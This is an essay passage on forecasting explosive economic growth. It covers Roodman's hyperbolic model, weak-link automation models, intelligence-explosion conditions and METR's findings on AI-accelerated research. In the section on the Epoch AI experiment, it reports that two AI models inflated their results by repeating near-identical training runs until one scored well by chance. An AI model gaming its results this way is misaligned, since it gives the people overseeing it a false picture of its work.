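The gap matters because the model's growth rate doubles each time output multiplies by about 3.5. Going from 2% to 7% takes about 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. Starting the model at 7% therefore skips about half of the doublings that lead to a growth explosion. The skipped doublings are also the slower ones, since each takes less time than the one before.

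The effect is easy to calculate. If growth is proportional to size raised to the power B, the time it takes the growth rate to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

years = (1 / B) × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁)

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, so g₁ is 0.30. The table compares this formula's results for B = 0.552 with the medians from his simulations.

| Growth rate in 2020 | 30% growth by the formula | 30% growth in Davidson's simulations |
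|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | about 2110 |

For the last row, Davidson multiplied the model's growth rate at every step by two sevenths. He also tried a second method, which he calls a growth multiplier. It starts from the current growth rate and changes it as the economy grows, instead of recalculating it from the level of output. Its median date for explosive growth is between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of step length. Both methods start with 2% growth in 2020 and delay explosive growth by roughly 70 to 100 years.

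A 2% rate is pessimistic for the world, which grew by about 3% a year between 2019 and 2025. Starting from 3% in 2025, the formula gives 2079. Davidson doesn't claim that his adjustments improve the model, and he warns that they go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow by chance. But he gives the adjusted model more weight than the original for the next few decades.

The failed independence test supports starting from the recent growth rate. If shocks were independent, a slow half-century would help predict the next one only through its effect on the size of the economy, and Roodman's procedure would be correct. But the errors come in long runs, so the current growth rate contains information that the size of the economy does not. Starting from that rate, however, gives up the simple link between size and growth that makes the long series useful. The dates then depend heavily on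 which recent growth rate one starts from, and the rise from there still relies on the old B.

Davidson also doubts the theory behind the extrapolation, because Roodman's model assumes that more output leads to more people, which is no longer true. He prefers models in which ideas get harder to find, so that technology grows steadily only while the number of researchers grows. He thinks these models explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the steadier growth since. If population stops growing, they predict a gradual slowdown. He would return to Roodman's curve only if output once again determined the number of workers.

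### Roodman's own reading

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. Like the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, he sees a singularity as a sign that a model has gone beyond the range where it applies and that something it leaves out has started to matter. Besides the time inventions take to spread, he names two omissions. People in the model invest fixed shares of output however fast the world changes, but real people would react to an approaching explosion or even foresee it. The model also assumes that production leaves its inputs intact, although it uses up natural resources.

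To show how natural resources can affect growth, Roodman took a simulated Stone Age economy whose output becomes infinite around 1800 and let its stock of resources grow by 0.1% a year while production depleted it. The growth in resources makes output take off about 1,000 years earlier. As output rises, it uses up resources faster than nature can renew them, and output collapses to zero. The economy accelerates for the same reasons as before, but its output never becomes infinite. Roodman hopes the collapse is unrealistic, not least because people would change their behaviour. He uses the simulation to argue that an infinity in a simple model is no reason to dismiss every model of accelerating growth.

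Roodman concludes that the human system is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he says the future could bring an economic surge larger than the industrial revolution or a collapse caused by environmental damage or runaway technology, but that a mixture of the two is more likely.

This conclusion is safer than a predicted date because it needs only a positive B, which every version of the fit produces. But it depends on the equation. Any positive B makes steady growth impossible in the long run, so fitting the model to a world whose growth had jumped a few times and then settled would lead to the same conclusion. Growth over the past 65 years has been steadier than the model predicts, and it has drifted downwards as the economy grew, whereas the instability in Roodman's account comes from growth speeding up as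 the economy gets larger.

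## From the historical curve to forecasts of AI-driven growth

Roodman thinks that if the pattern of long-run history continues, another economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI. He notes that computers already perform their basic operations a million times faster than brains. But nothing in his output series concerns AI, so the forecast needs a separate argument for why growth once sped up as the economy got larger, why that stopped, and why AI might make it happen again.

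### The loop that broke and how AI could repair it

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because more output supports more people, who have more of the ideas that raise output. This feedback ended when families chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer brought extra inventors.

AI that can do research and other work would restore that step, because people can use output to build more AI. A human researcher takes more than 20 years to raise and train, but a company with twice the revenue can buy twice the chips and run twice as many AI workers.

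Roodman's example economy, with exponents of 0.3 each for labour, capital and skills and 0.1 for natural resources, shows how much this could matter. Let S be the sum of the exponents of the inputs that people can make with output. If technology affects only its own growth, output explodes when

φ > 1 − 1/(1 − S)

As before, φ describes how each advance affects the next, and Roodman's figure for the United States since 1930 is about −3.

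| Economy | S | Output explodes if φ is above | Result at φ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers, whose number does not depend on output | 0.6 | −1.5 | Growth only as long as the workforce grows |
| AI workers, made with output | 0.9 | −9 | Explosion |
| AI workers, but natural resources have an exponent of 0.3 | 0.7 | −2.3 | Growth fades |

With the same pessimistic φ of −3, growth explodes once output can buy labour, but only if the exponent on natural resources, which measures how much they matter to production, is below 0.25.

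### What the argument needs from history

None of this depends on a list of milestones. Even if recency bias produced every chart from Kurzweil's to Panov's, people could still turn output into AI workers, and the table would stay the same. A perfect hyperbola in world output over 12,000 years would not guarantee the argument either, because it would describe a feedback loop that worked through people having children. We could not learn from it whether AI will be able to do all the work that matters, or how much harder the next idea will be to find.

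Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a post from a series on why this century may be the most important in history, distinguishes two uses that history still has here. One is to support the theory, because if the loop made growth accelerate in the past, it is more plausible that it could do so again. The post concedes that this support would disappear if better data showed a few distinct growth modes instead of a steady acceleration, which would somewhat weaken the overall case.

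The other use is to answer the objection that explosive growth would break a long pattern of constant growth and so needs exceptionally strong evidence. A history of jumps does this almost as well as a smooth curve, since both show that growth rates have changed before. This use is safer because even Garfinkel, who found little evidence of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, agrees that growth rates rose around that time.

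However, growth looks more constant over some periods than others. The economist Charles Jones points out that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. That period includes the arrival of electricity, the car and the computer, so history also supports the view that AI will resemble earlier technologies. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones nevertheless considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth.

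### From Davidson's report to models of automation

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy examined both Roodman's curve and what growth theory implies if AI can replace workers. According to Cold Takes' summary of the report, most models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. Growth would begin to speed up earlier if automation ran faster than in the past, and automating research alone would probably be enough for explosive growth. The outcome in these models depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, which the historical curve doesn't include.

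Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the arguments in 2023. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was justified. Epoch AI later built its own growth model, which *GATE* (2025) describes. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks that AI does and tasks that people do, but represents their severity with a single constant, ρ. *GATE* acknowledges that real patterns are probably much richer and will change over time. The model also leaves out regulation that could stop AI from doing certain jobs, such as those of lawyers and judges.

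Because of these models, economists now argue less about ancient population figures and more about automation. Both sides mostly accept that full automation could cause explosive growth, but they disagree about how close to full automation the economy must come and how long that would take.

### Weak links

Tasks that stay slow can limit total output, which is the strongest economic case for caution. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with infinite amounts of some tasks.

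Suppose AI suddenly performs some tasks without limit, while people do exactly as much of everything else as before. Their formula for output then implies

new output / old output = (1 − share)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where the share is the part of the value of output that those tasks accounted for beforehand.

| Share of output that AI makes unlimited | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.5) | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.8) |
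|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 million |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at a σ of 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. Charles Jones similarly notes that a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

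The table also shows that, even at a σ of 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold if 1% of tasks remain slow. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, that would take about 18 years. The weak-links objection therefore rules out infinite output but not a long spell of explosive growth. Whether such a spell happens depends on how quickly AI takes over the other 99% of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti estimate from historical data that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but everything else had improved as it did, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

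Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation, and run two versions of the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. They mark these numbers as preliminary.

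The same equations produce two very different outcomes, so the disagreement is mostly about which part of the past AI will resemble. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the paper, reports that the paper's fastest scenario has 13% growth in 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

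Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out what is new about AI. In the model, research improves all tasks together, but real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself separately from the rest of the economy. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

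*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that includes bottlenecks and a network of innovation, and in which output can still become infinite if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The survey contrasts this with earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back even though AI could in principle generate ideas on its own.

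Other economists ask which weak link would last longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work. In its model, people keep some of the work even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. If computing power is limited, a very high cost of automating such a task can be enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies verification as the last bottleneck. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, people must verify it, and this remaining 1% would prevent a singularity. By the formula above, output could still rise a hundredfold if σ is 0.5.

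### When ideas get harder to find

A weak link limits how much AI can contribute to research today, and each discovery may also make the next one harder. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that AI systems could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that any one slow step can hold back the process, that physical limits on computing will eventually constrain progress, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in ability. He also thinks that such an extraordinary claim about growth needs far stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

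Thorstad's points make the explosion less likely but do not rule it out, because each new idea can take more research effort while the number of AI researchers grows even faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses this as a condition that researchers could measure, based on how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is below one, progress adds too little labour to sustain its pace, so growth slows.

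In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and nothing else limits the work. Calling the number of doublings r, the growth equation for research labour then has

B = (r − 1) / r

which has the same form as Roodman's formula for an economy that produces all its own inputs. At an r of 1.2, B is about 0.17, and each doubling of research labour takes 89% as long as the one before. If the initial doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into about nine years. At an r of 0.8, B is −0.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and nothing explodes.

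The paper applies a similar test to capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If capability improves too slowly, people become the limiting factor. If capability improves but efficiency does not, the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run stays fixed, and a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. The paper compares efficiency gains in AI research to population growth in Kremer's model.

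Nobody knows r with much confidence. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI warn that the debate over how far AI could speed up its own development rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence.

### Evidence from inside AI research

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

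Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress since October 2025, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks, ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

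Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. This weakens the evidence, because the public can check the benchmark analysis but not the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress, which comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each supplied half of past progress and computing power stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of research labour, and a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour.

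She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Her best guess is that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Staff informally report a speedup of around twelve times, though people are not always good judges of their own productivity.

Under the weak-link formula, if researchers and experiments each account for half of the work and σ is 0.5, even unlimited research labour can only double the speed of discovery, less than the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra's reasoning requires. So if METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, bottlenecks in AI research must be weaker than a σ of 0.5 implies. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4, discovery needs to run only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which a σ of 0.5 allows.

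Cotra warns in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR measured a single change of pace, and a one-time, lasting doubling of speed would produce the same figure as the start of a continuing acceleration. Similarly, a single jump in population growth can look like hyperbolic growth. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against a one-time jump that is already over.

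Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, and Cotra argued that METR's findings showed the company had already crossed it. A few days later, in an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

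Tests of AI working alone give much lower results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a correction for slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

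Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of its results, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as thinking of one. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far higher than models from a year earlier would have.

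Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but not yet on open-ended research. This fits METR's results, in which AI speeds people up but does not replace them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic researchers described signs that this might change soon. In the growth models' terms, the loop has not closed because people are still a weak link in AI research.

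### From faster AI research to faster growth

Faster AI research raises world output only if better models do more of the world's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on the regular work of their own organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

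Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox" in which benchmark scores rise quickly while the economic impact of AI seems to grow more slowly. They suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, that designers set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. METR's doubling trend also measures progress on benchmarks, so the same doubts apply to it.

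Growth in world output has not sped up yet, and the IMF's growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are close to those for the three years before. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade differ widely but are modest. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti.

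Slow growth today counts against Roodman's equation, which predicts current growth of nearly 8%. It counts much less against the argument from automation, because weak links keep growth close to normal until AI has taken over most tasks. As a rough estimate from the formula, with σ at 0.5, AI that made a tenth of all work unlimited would raise output by only 11%. Spread over a decade, that would add about one percentage point to yearly growth, much like an ordinary boom.

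### How much weight to give the outside view

To decide how much Roodman's outside view should affect a forecast, we can mix it with another view and vary the weights. Suppose the outside view gives a 50% chance of an explosion by 2047, its median date, even though there are good reasons to distrust that date. Suppose an inside view, based on slowing population growth and steady productivity, gives 1%. The mixed forecast is

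chance = weight × 50% + (1 − weight) × 1%

| Weight on the outside view | Chance of an explosion by 2047 | Share of that chance from the outside view |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.45% | 72% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 93% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 98% |

Even at a weight of 5%, most of the risk comes from the model that the forecaster barely believes. This is why, as Roodman argues, a small weight is enough to make unlikely, very high outcomes more probable, while the typical outcome hardly changes. In all three rows an explosion by 2047 is less likely than not, but at 5% it is more than three times as likely as on the inside view alone.

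The weight on Roodman's model should change with the evidence. By a rough calculation, about one in five of the model's paths have growth as slow as the world's between 2019 and 2025. If such slow growth had an 80% chance on the inside view, those six years cut the odds on Roodman's model to a quarter of what they were. A forecaster who gave the model a weight of 20% in 2019 should now give it about 6%.

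The inside view could also be much higher than 1%. Someone who takes METR's result and the automation models seriously might put the chance at 20% without looking at any data from before 1950. Giving the outside view a 5% weight would then raise the forecast only to 21.5%. The historical curve therefore matters most to people who would otherwise consider an explosion nearly impossible.

Averaging forecasts causes a different problem, because an explosion in Roodman's model means infinite output. Giving the model any weight above zero makes the average forecast for 2047 infinite. A planner who compared policies by expected output would then base every choice on this model, even if its weight were one in a billion. The natural objection is that an infinite average shows that the forecaster is using the model outside the range where it works, and Roodman himself interprets infinities this way.

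The average is still not meaningful if a large finite number replaces infinity. The next table gives average output in 2047, as a multiple of today's, for two guesses at how much output an explosion would bring. It assumes that output doubles by then if there is no explosion.

| Weight on the outside view | Average if an explosion multiplies output by 10 | Average if it multiplies output by 1,000 |
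|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 36 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 110 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 256 |

The average depends mostly on the guess about how large the explosion would be, and Roodman's equation can't inform that guess because it puts no ceiling on output. But the chance of an explosion doesn't depend on the ceiling, so a forecaster can use the model to estimate that chance without accepting its output figures.
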